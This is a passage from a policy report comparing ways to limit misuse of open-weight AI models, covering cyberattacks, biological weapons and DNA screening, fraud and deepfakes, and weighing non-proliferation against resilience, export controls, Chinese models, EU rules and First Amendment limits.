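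VulnCheck's data give his view some support. VulnCheck attributed 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic's work and knew of only two that attackers had exploited. But victims often discover intrusions late, and attackers may be using flaws that Anthropic never found. The evidence fits a damaging period of disruption better than a collapse, though it covers only the first few months.

For cyberattacks, the most useful control points are the companies that write the software and the organisations that install it. Restricting a model helps by giving them time. Judging by the Glasswing figures, much of this time seems to be wasted unless someone also pays for checking, repair and installation. Anthropic has since announced that it will shift its support towards this work.

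### Biological weapons and the supply of DNA

A model can explain a laboratory procedure, but Kapoor and Narayanan point out that a biological attack also requires materials, specialised equipment and practical know-how. Each gives society a chance to intervene. Laboratories that hold dangerous organisms can control access and keep records. Equipment suppliers can ask who is buying and why. Practical skill is harder to regulate, but it takes time to learn, usually from experienced colleagues who may notice if someone's work makes no sense.

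An attacker must get past every one of these barriers, so the chances of passing each one multiply. Suppose an attack requires five steps and a small group has a 30% chance of succeeding at each. Its overall chance is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. If a model raises the chance to 60% for the two steps that depend mainly on knowledge, the overall chance quadruples to about 0.97%. If stricter controls then cut the chance of obtaining the materials from 30% to 5%, the overall chance falls to about 0.16%, lower than before the model existed. The steps are not fully independent, since a trained biologist is likely to do well at several. Even so, a strong control on one step can compensate for weaker controls on others.

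DNA orders are a promising place for such a control. Many biologists buy DNA from companies that make it to order. A company that screens its orders checks who the customer is and compares the requested genetic sequence with known sequences from dangerous organisms and toxins. A vaccine researcher may have a good reason to order a matching sequence, so staff don't have to refuse every match. They can ask for evidence of the project and of the laboratory's permission to do it. Screening places little burden on most customers, because they order nothing dangerous.

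Screening DNA orders leaves several gaps. Some companies may not do it, especially where the law doesn't require it, and a buyer with bad intentions will look for them. Screening by companies with 80% of sales may therefore stop far fewer than 80% of deliberate attempts. Some laboratories have machines that make DNA on site, so no outside company sees the sequence unless the machine's manufacturer builds in a check. Software that looks for similarity to known threats may miss new ones. Screening also can't stop someone from obtaining a dangerous organism without ordering DNA.

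Kapoor and Narayanan propose better screening, closer tracking of dangerous materials, and tests in which trusted experts look for weaknesses in these controls. These measures would help against any attacker, with or without AI. But they are still largely proposals, and a government that relies on them has to fund and enforce them and persuade other countries to do the same.

Incomplete defences matter more for biological weapons than for fraud because one failure could be disastrous. A bank that misses one fraud in five can refund the victims and learn from their cases, but a government that misses one engineered disease may face an epidemic before it has a vaccine. Someone who downloads a model today can also keep it for 20 years. If downstream defences have a 99% chance of holding each year, the chance that they never fail in that time is only 82%.

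That strengthens the case for acting before release, by withholding the weights or filtering the training data. Refusals are a poor substitute, and CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models it was compared with.

The case is weaker when a model's marginal risk is small. Better screening is still worthwhile either way, because it also covers people using models that are already public.

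### Fraud by email and by telephone

Fraud doesn't require rare materials or much technical skill. A language model that is too weak to attack a company's network, and small enough to run on a home computer, can write a convincing email. Restricting new models would therefore leave fraudsters with most of what they need.

Before anyone reads a message, email services can check whether it came from the domain it claims, whether that domain has a bad reputation, where its links lead and whether thousands of similar messages have arrived at once. These checks work whether a person or an AI wrote the message. AI removes the spelling mistakes that used to give some fraudsters away, but it doesn't give them a trustworthy address.

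A filter has to improve as the number of fraudulent emails grows, or more of them will get through. If it blocks 95% of 1,000 fraudulent emails, 50 get through. If AI doubles the number sent, the filter must block 97.5% to keep the total at 50, which means halving the share it misses. Large email services handle enough messages to make this improvement realistic.

Filters work much less well when a criminal has taken over a real account, because the message comes from the right address and may continue a genuine conversation. At one bank in Project Glasswing, someone broke into a customer's email account and backed up the deception with fake phone calls. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview helped the bank detect and stop the $1.5 million transfer. This is a single success reported by the company that sells the model, so it doesn't show how often such a system would work, but it does show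 that a bank can still stop a fraud after the deception has succeeded by email and phone.

Telephone fraud is harder to filter. A criminal can copy someone's voice from a recording and call a relative or colleague, pretending to be in trouble or to need an urgent payment. Fake caller ID can make the number look familiar. The phone company may be able to block a suspicious number, but it doesn't normally listen to the conversation. Software that looks for artificial speech has to work on compressed, noisy audio and decide before the victim agrees to pay.

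The person who answers a call can hang up and ring back on a number they already have. Companies can require a second employee to approve large payments. Both habits work even against a perfect imitation of a voice, because they don't depend on recognising it. They are also easy to forget when a daughter seems to be crying on the phone. Shevlane and Dafoe's concern about defences that require people to give up useful habits also applies.

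Banks are in a better position because the money usually has to pass through them. They can check that the recipient's name matches the account details, delay an unusual transfer or call the customer on a known number. The sums can be large enough to justify some inconvenience from these checks. In 2024 the FBI received 21,442 complaints of business email compromise, in which criminals trick organisations or individuals into sending money. Reported losses were $2.77 billion, an average of about $129,000 per complaint. The figures cover fraud with and without AI, and many victims never report it.

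If one transfer in 10,000 is fraudulent, and a bank's fraud check catches 60% of the frauds but delays 0.5% of lawful transfers, the bank delays about 83 lawful transfers for every fraud it catches. That would be intolerable for buying groceries but reasonable for a first payment of $129,000 to a new supplier, if the delay means a five-minute phone call.

As with card fraud in the United States, liability gives British banks a reason to make these checks. Since October 2024, British payment firms have generally had to reimburse individuals and small businesses tricked into making domestic bank transfers, up to £85,000 per claim. The sender's and recipient's firms split the cost, so the firm that opened an account for the criminal also loses money. Fraudsters can respond by asking for cryptocurrency or gift cards instead, or by persuading the victim to lie to the bank. Bank checks therefore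 need support from the other businesses that criminals use to collect money.

### Comparing the harms

The table ranks control points by how much harm they can realistically reduce now. It also includes sexual deepfakes, and it splits fraud into email and telephone calls because they need different defences.

| Harm | Best control point | Why | Weakest link | What would change the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
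| Sexual deepfakes | Hosting sites, suppliers of nudifiers, and platforms | They can remove abusive models, tools and images with little loss to lawful users | Re-uploaded models and images made privately at home | Evidence that nearly all blocked users find another tool would favour work on images and offenders |
| Cyberattacks | Software makers and the organisations that install their updates | One fix can protect every user, and defenders can search with the same models | Volunteer maintainers, and hospitals, schools and agencies that update slowly | Attacks that regularly outpace repairs would strengthen the case for restricting models for longer |
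| Biological weapons | Developers before release, together with suppliers of DNA and other materials | One failure could kill many people, and downstream controls are incomplete | Sellers that do not screen orders, and materials obtained elsewhere | Near-universal screening and faster vaccines, or evidence that models add little, would weaken the case for restriction |
| Fraud by email | Email services | They can check the sender, links and sending pattern, whoever wrote the text | Messages from genuine accounts that criminals have taken over | More account takeovers would make bank checks more important |
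| Fraud by telephone | Banks and other payment firms | They can stop the money even if the voice is convincing | Victims who override warnings, and payments that nobody can reverse | Reliable caller verification would let phone companies stop more fraud earlier |

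## Choosing between limiting access and building defences

Of the harms compared above, biological weapons are the only one for which the developer is among those best placed to act first. Policymakers still tend to treat open-weight models as a single problem and argue about whether to stop dangerous ones from spreading or prepare for their spread. Writers on AI policy call the first approach non-proliferation, a term from nuclear arms control, and use it to mean keeping a capable model away from people who would misuse it. The second is resilience, society's capacity to withstand and recover from misuse, whichever model the attacker used.

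### The argument for resilience

Kapoor and Narayanan make a detailed case for resilience in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They were replying to the writer Derek Thompson, who had argued that AI poses new and unpredictable dangers. Thompson thought these justified extraordinary measures, such as stopping companies from selling products that are too dangerous. The reply has four premises:

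1. Non-proliferation depends on one barrier.
2. That barrier can hold for only a few months.
3. Making it hold longer would take more and more government power.
4. Resilience reduces harm from any model, whoever made it.

Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that governments should make resilience the priority.

If a country relies on a single barrier, one failure removes all the protection. A company might leak a model's weights, a foreign rival might publish something equivalent, or researchers might find a much cheaper way to train one. Several weaker defences can be safer. If three defences each stop 60% of attacks and fail independently, together they stop about 94%, and if one collapses, the other two still stop 84%. This is only a reason not to rely on non-proliferation alone, since a country that restricts a model can also screen DNA orders.

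The claim about months fits the measured gap between open-weight and closed models, which is roughly four to seven months on hacking tests. Kapoor and Narayanan contrast AI with nuclear weapons. Stopping the spread of nuclear weapons has taken inspectors, treaties, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, even though a bomb requires enriched uranium, which is hard to get. They argue that AI has no equivalent bottleneck because the main techniques are widely known. Advanced chips come closest, but Kapoor and Narayanan regard export controls on them as a modest measure that cannot keep a dangerous capability from the public for long.

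To hold a capability back for years, governments would have to license new releases, restrict open weights and perhaps control who may use closed models. Kapoor and Narayanan want anyone who favours such measures to state in advance where they would stop. They consider a measure more extraordinary if it acts before anyone has demonstrated harm, burdens people who did not cause the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. The June order that led Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 arguably did all three. A law that required tests before the release of the most capable models would at least go through normal lawmaking.

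They support this worry with two historical examples. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, a US senator introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute bomb-making information on the internet. Congress eventually passed a narrower version that applied only to people who knowingly aided a crime. The government also restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and executive action later rolled back those controls, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

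Not all of this history supports their fear of escalation, because in both cases the government ended up with less power than it had sought. Dynamite is a better example for them, because terrorists' use of it led to a lasting expansion of government surveillance.

The premise that resilience works against any model has the best support, since restrictions on new releases can't affect models people already have. Kapoor and Narayanan's example is computer worms, programs that spread by themselves across networks and caused billions of dollars of damage. Companies responded by improving browsers and operating systems, testing software automatically, paying people who reported flaws and getting better at installing fixes. Governments did not restrict access to computers.

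### What resilience can't be relied on to do

Building defences is slow, and often nobody pays for it. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that this is true of the US federal government, which would have to pass laws, find money, coordinate its agencies and help many hospitals, schools and local authorities. Restricting a company is much easier, because the president can do it alone and the company bears most of the burden. They think governments should get better at ordinary policymaking. Until they do, it is unfair to judge non-proliferation by how governments would really enforce it while assuming that an ideal government would fund resilience.

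Restrictions have the same weakness, though. A government that can't organise hospital security may also run a licensing system badly. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the June order arbitrary because it wasn't based on a formal testing process or an agreed threshold.

Some harms could also outrun adaptation. Societies usually adapt by learning from early failures, but the first engineered epidemic could already be a catastrophe.

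Finally, even a short delay can be valuable. Kapoor and Narayanan partly accept this, since they think testing before release could give defenders more time and restricting access to the most advanced systems might help in the short run. They therefore disagree with supporters of restriction mainly about how long a delay can last and how much is worth sacrificing for it.

### Adaptation buffers

Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, agrees with supporters of non-proliferation that AI could make catastrophic attacks much easier, that some people will attempt them, and that society can't yet reliably prevent them. But she rejects the conclusion that the only answer is to block the spread of models with this capability indefinitely. She attributes that view to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, whose strategy combines tracking advanced chips, securing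 the weights of dangerous models, and building in safeguards that make models less helpful to attackers.

Toner's objection depends on a distinction between two kinds of policy target. A frontier target covers the most advanced models at any given time, which only a few companies can afford to build. A fixed-capability target covers a particular ability, such as helping a novice to engineer smallpox. The frontier stays expensive, but the cost of any fixed capability falls quickly once somebody has achieved it. Preventing misuse usually means controlling a fixed capability, so the policy has to cover more people every year.

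In Toner's comparison, nuclear non-proliferation would have become just as difficult if each advance in bomb design had reduced the uranium required. Inspectors would have started by watching large enrichment plants and ended up watching anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

The cost of language models shows how fast this can happen. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports that the computing to train OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020. Two years later, another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing than GPT-3. A licensing system for models at GPT-3's level would have started with very few developers to supervise and soon had dozens.

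Toner therefore wants governments to treat the time before a dangerous capability becomes widely available as an "adaptation buffer". This buffer resembles the preparation window between closed and open-weight models, but it can begin earlier, as soon as experts can clearly see a capability coming. Governments can lengthen it by forecasting the capability sooner or delaying its spread. Toner supports limited delays, including the current practice where companies keep their most advanced models closed and open equivalents follow months or years later.

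How people use the time matters most. Toner suggests teaching the operators of power and water systems about coming attacks, putting the best models' abilities into defensive software, and planning how to recover from a major attack. For biological threats, she lists DNA order screening, vaccines and drugs that work against many pathogens, stockpiles of protective equipment, and better disease monitoring. She is not an expert in either field and offers these only as examples of the scale of work needed.

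She also admits that the strategy may fail. A buffer could be too short, or several new threats could arrive at once. Someone could discover a technique that suddenly makes published models much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer.

Toner adds that many supporters of non-proliferation, when pressed, want something close to her own position. They would delay open releases of new capabilities by a year or two and use the time to prepare. But they argue in public as though the restrictions would be permanent, so their opponents respond to a much more intrusive plan than the supporters intend.

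### Avoid, defend and remedy

Bernardi and colleagues also combine the two strategies, but focus on the kinds of defence available. They trace harm through five stages: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Withholding a model or training it to refuse requests acts on the first two stages. Adaptation covers the three later stages, and they divide it into three types.

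- Avoidance makes harmful use harder or riskier. A company can hide its employees' contact details from fraudsters, and police can make punishment more likely.
- Defence stops an attempted misuse from succeeding. The company can filter suspicious emails and let only a few employees see its most sensitive files.
- Remedy limits the damage after an attack succeeds. A hospital can have backup power, and a city can practise restarting its electricity grid.

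Remedies are easy to overlook because they don't prevent attacks. But unlike most measures in the earlier chapters, they are hardly affected by displacement. A hospital that can restore its records from backups loses less, whichever route the attacker took.

Bernardi and colleagues compare the overall approach with climate policy, in which governments both reduce emissions and prepare for the warming that happens anyway. Adaptation accounts for 27% of climate spending, according to an international estimate. Bernardi and colleagues want adaptation to AI to complement restrictions on AI capabilities rather than replace them, and they recommend staged release to give society more time to adapt. Like Toner, they think restrictions on the most advanced models at any given time may stay practical for longer than restrictions on every model above a fixed level of ability.

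They define resilience as the capacity to keep adapting by spotting a risk, choosing a response, carrying it out and checking whether it worked. This can be slow, and societies took decades to act against smoking after its harms were widely understood. Societies have much less time to adapt to AI, and its part in causing a particular harm can be harder to trace.

### The case for restricting the most dangerous releases

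The best current case for restriction is much narrower than the permanent system that Toner criticises. It applies to a model that, if released, would be the first open-weight model to help many people cause mass deaths, while defences against that harm are weak. The developer would have to test the most dangerous version an attacker could make, and an independent body would check the results. If the model crossed a published threshold, the developer would keep the weights closed until defences improved or another company released an equivalent.

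Restricting downloads of a new model would not affect most lawful users. Hospitals and physicists could still download every existing model, and could probably use the new one through its developer's servers. The restriction would also be reversible, unlike a release.

Several writers support parts of this case. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* opposes a ban on open-weight models but argues that their developers should have to reduce foreseeable risks to acceptable levels. Transformer suggests a licensing system may be necessary, but calls for legislation and formal tests instead of improvised orders. Even Just Security, which rejects export controls on open-source models as porous and ineffective, suggests deciding how to release each model based on its risks.

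The restriction's main weakness is that one country can't impose it on the world. An American law might stop OpenAI from releasing a model while a Chinese developer such as Z.ai or Moonshot AI published a similar one. The restriction would be more useful if China applied a comparable limit, or if American developers were clearly ahead in the dangerous capability.

The case for limiting access also depends on reliable tests. A threshold set too low will restrict models that add little to what people can already do, while one set too high will allow the release of a dangerous model that can't be recalled. For biological weapons, the possible number of deaths justifies accepting some unnecessary delays. The balance is less clear for hacking, because defenders also lose access to a tool they could run on their own systems. Delays would achieve little against sexual deepfakes, because most of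 the models needed to make them can already be downloaded.

### How much a delay is worth

An illustrative calculation shows why a delay and the work done during it should be considered together. A hypothetical defence takes 12 months to build and grows stronger at a steady rate, so it gives a quarter of its full protection after three months and half after six. Exposure is the missing protection added up over time. A month with no defence counts as one unprotected month, and a month with half the defence in place counts as half.

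If the dangerous capability spreads at month 4, a third of the defence is ready and two-thirds is missing. The missing part shrinks steadily to nothing over the next eight months, so the total exposure is half of 8 × 2/3, or about 2.7 unprotected months. In general, for a capability that spreads at month t,

exposure = (12 − t)² ÷ 24

| When the capability spreads | Exposure if building starts at month 0 | Exposure if building starts when the capability spreads |
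|---|---|---|
| Month 4 | 2.7 months | 6 months |
| Month 10 | 0.17 months | 6 months |

Delaying the capability's spread from month 4 to month 10 removes 94% of the exposure if people build defences throughout. If they wait until it spreads before they start, the delay only postpones the same six months of exposure.

Starting work on the defence six months earlier has the same effect as delaying the spread by six months, because only the time between the start and the spread matters. An earlier start also doesn't restrict lawful users, which is a strong argument for Toner's interest in forecasting. Building the defence faster, in eight months instead of 12, would cut exposure after a spread at month 4 from 2.7 months to 1. Achieving the same reduction by delay alone would mean delaying the spread by about three more months.

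The result changes for other kinds of defence. A vaccine may give no protection until it is finished, so a spread at month 4 leaves eight unprotected months and a spread at month 10 leaves two. If a defence takes three years to build at a steady rate, the same six-month delay reduces exposure from about 14.2 months to 9.4. That saves more than in the 12-month case, but most of the exposure remains. For a long project, starting early therefore matters much more than delaying the release slightly.

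These figures measure time but not harm, and a month without protection does far more harm when the threat is a new disease than when it is fraud.

### American export controls and published weights

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required a licence to export the weights of certain advanced closed models. National Law Review's *The Parting Blow* (2025) explains that the rule covered models trained with at least 10²⁶ mathematical operations. Officials would normally have approved exports to close allies and refused them elsewhere.

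The rule exempted open-weight models. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) stressed that it did not inhibit their publication in any way. A developer would therefore have faced stricter treatment for sending weights to one customer in Brazil than for publishing them for anyone to download.

The exemption existed because American export rules did not cover published software and technology. It extended to most models that other people built from published weights, unless they added a very large amount of further training. It also loosened the controls on closed models, which needed no licence if their developers had used less computing than the most advanced published model required. Each larger open release would therefore have exempted more closed models. That makes sense if computing is a good measure of danger and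 the published model is just as dangerous as the closed ones, but it also lets the permitted level of risk rise with each larger release.

The rule never took effect in practice. On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule and told officials not to enforce it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) argued that the rule would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries. The rule controlled developers' transfers of closed weights abroad, and it could not have recalled copies already in circulation.

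Export controls can act before a model exists. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that they can still reduce the risks of open weights if governments apply them at the right points. One obvious point is access to computing. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that provide significant computing to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It also requires licences to export such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, to prevent their diversion to China.

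American companies are also making distillation harder. According to Zhou (2026) in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, Anthropic banned tens of thousands of accounts and restricted what users could extract from its models' reasoning. Anthropic reported that these measures cut the extractable material by 90 to 99%. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* reports that pressure from the government and American rivals threatens methods Chinese developers have long relied on.

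These measures might delay the successors to GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, though it is too early to tell by how much. They can't affect copies of models that people already have. Toner's distinction applies here too, since chip controls can reduce the number of companies able to build the largest computing clusters but won't stop someone from running an older model on eight graphics cards.

### Options for Chinese models in the United States

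Most of the other American proposals concern Chinese open-weight models after their release. As of November 20, 2026, US officials had not punished or directly restricted the companies that developed these models, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026).

One option is the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that exporters need a licence to supply with American technology. Stan reported in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (2026) that a government panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. A listing would make it harder for a developer to buy chips and services. By itself, it would not stop an American from downloading the developer's models, and it would have no effect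 on existing copies.

Congress has considered limiting which AI models the government itself may use. The China FIREWALL Act, which two members of the House of Representatives introduced on October 1, would stop federal agencies from buying or using Chinese AI models and software built on them. A section of the Senate's annual defence bill would require similar limits for the Defense Department. Zhou notes that this section also covers models made from a restricted one by fine-tuning, compression, distillation or merging. Neither proposal had become law by mid-October.

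Procurement limits are unusual because they can reach copies already in use. The House bill would require agencies to remove covered applications from their systems, but it would not apply to copies held by criminals. Contractors might also stop using Chinese models in their other work, because keeping separate versions of a product for government customers is expensive.

Another proposal would make companies liable for hosting Chinese models. This could have a large effect on a model such as Kimi K3, which few people can run themselves, but little effect on small models. Lawfare, a website on national security law, reported that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations had signed a letter against broad restrictions on open models.

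Airbnb told Reuters that it runs the Chinese models it uses through American service providers, so making hosts liable could interrupt its access. According to the same report, Thomson Reuters runs a retrained version of Alibaba's Qwen on its own infrastructure, where a rule for outside hosts wouldn't apply.

Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) also points to firms that provide access to models, but it wants the government to abandon export controls that fail to achieve their aims. Regulating these firms is more practical than controlling the weights themselves, as long as the law deals with identifiable misuse. A blanket rule against hosting Chinese models would cut off legitimate users such as hospitals along with hackers.

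The mildest proposal, which the administration was still discussing in November, would require American companies to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. AsiaOne reported that it was unclear whether the idea was gaining support. Disclosure might lead some businesses to switch models, but a fraudster would ignore the requirement.

The American proposals mainly address dependence on Chinese technology, data security and alleged copying from American models. They may serve those aims but are poorly suited to preventing misuse. A procurement ban does nothing about sexual deepfakes, and an attacker can choose an American open-weight model instead of a Chinese one.

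The White House has a separate, officially voluntary programme for testing the cyber risks of advanced models before release. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports, citing three people familiar with the policy, that the programme covers leading American models but exempts open-weight ones. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the government had not published the framework it finalised in August. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the programme a de facto licensing system and notes that it is still unclear which models it covers.

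The exemption made some sense when open-weight models were well behind. But the framework applies to models that their developers can still change or withdraw, and exempts models that nobody can recall. After GLM-5.3, a better rule would consider both a model's capabilities and whether its release can be reversed.

### China and the European Union

China's government is better placed than America's to influence Chinese developers before they publish. In October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft exempts technology already made public in papers or open-source releases, and gives other open-source exports a simpler licensing process. The controls would therefore apply to developers before release, not to existing copies. They could affect the worldwide supply more than an American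 restriction would if officials used the licences to hold back dangerous models, but would change very little if officials granted licences automatically.

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, gives open models lighter duties. Developers of general-purpose models must prepare technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the models, but those that publish their weights under a free and open-source licence don't have to unless the model poses a "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk when training uses more than 10²⁵ operations, one-tenth of the American rule's threshold. Above that level, developers of both open and closed models must test for serious risks, reduce them and report serious incidents.

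The Act again regulates these models mainly through the developer. The European Commission can also ask developers to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine those that don't comply. A developer could fully recall a closed model, but not the copies of an open-weight model that others have downloaded. For open-weight models, the duty to test before release is therefore much more useful than the power to seek a recall afterwards.

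### The First Amendment

Any American law that required permission to publish model weights would face a constitutional challenge. Under the First Amendment, courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which block speech before it is published.

The closest precedent concerns encryption. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics, wanted to share an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper describing it, but the State Department refused permission for both. As Lawfare recounts, a district court ruled that the paper and the program's source code were speech, and that the restriction was an unconstitutional prior restraint.

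Weights may be different from source code, because programmers can read source code but nobody can understand a model by reading billions of numbers. Another article in Lawfare nevertheless describes large language models as a form of "pure speech", on the grounds that developers make them from human expression. If courts agreed, they would apply strict scrutiny, which would require the government to have a compelling reason for its restriction and to tailor it narrowly.

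Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues that a model's outputs are poorly described as one person communicating with another, but accepts that some laws about weights could still be unconstitutional. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks the question is unsettled and recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system regardless.

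This favours the narrow case for restriction, because a published threshold, a quick decision and a right of appeal would be easier to defend in court than an open-ended power to block releases. The question mainly affects controls on publishing and hosting weights, and doesn't arise when a hospital installs a software update or a bank delays a suspicious payment. Removing images from platforms raises different free-speech problems, as the dispute over the Take It Down Act shows.

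### Comparing the four levels

The table compares the places where governments and companies can intervene. The target level includes banks and DNA suppliers, which can stop an attack shortly before it succeeds. The ratings for displacement and evidence are judgements, because few studies have measured how much harm these measures prevent.

| Level | Who must act | Displacement | Durability | Cost to lawful users | Strength of evidence |
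|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Developers, and governments with power over them | High if an equivalent model is available, lower if the model would be the first of its kind | Withholding works until someone publishes an equivalent, and filtering until someone retrains the model | High for withholding, low for well-targeted data filtering | Good that recall fails, moderate for filtering in small models, weak for the amount of misuse prevented |
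| Hosting | Hosting sites, cloud companies and the payment firms that serve them | Substantial for small models that people re-upload, lower for models that need a data centre | Requires constant enforcement | Low for abusive tailored models, high for base models | Good counts of models and copies, but no direct measure of abuse prevented |
| Platform | Social networks, search engines, app stores and email services | Moderate, as some people move to private channels or other tools | Matching keeps blocking known images, but new images and tools require new action | Usually low, apart from wrongful removals | Moderate, with clear falls in the availability of some tools but little data on harm |
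| Target | Software makers, organisations at risk, banks and DNA suppliers | Low for the protected target, though attackers may choose a weaker one | High with regular maintenance, and independent of the model used | Low for most users, but expensive for some defenders | Good for individual software fixes, weaker for slow-moving organisations and DNA screening |
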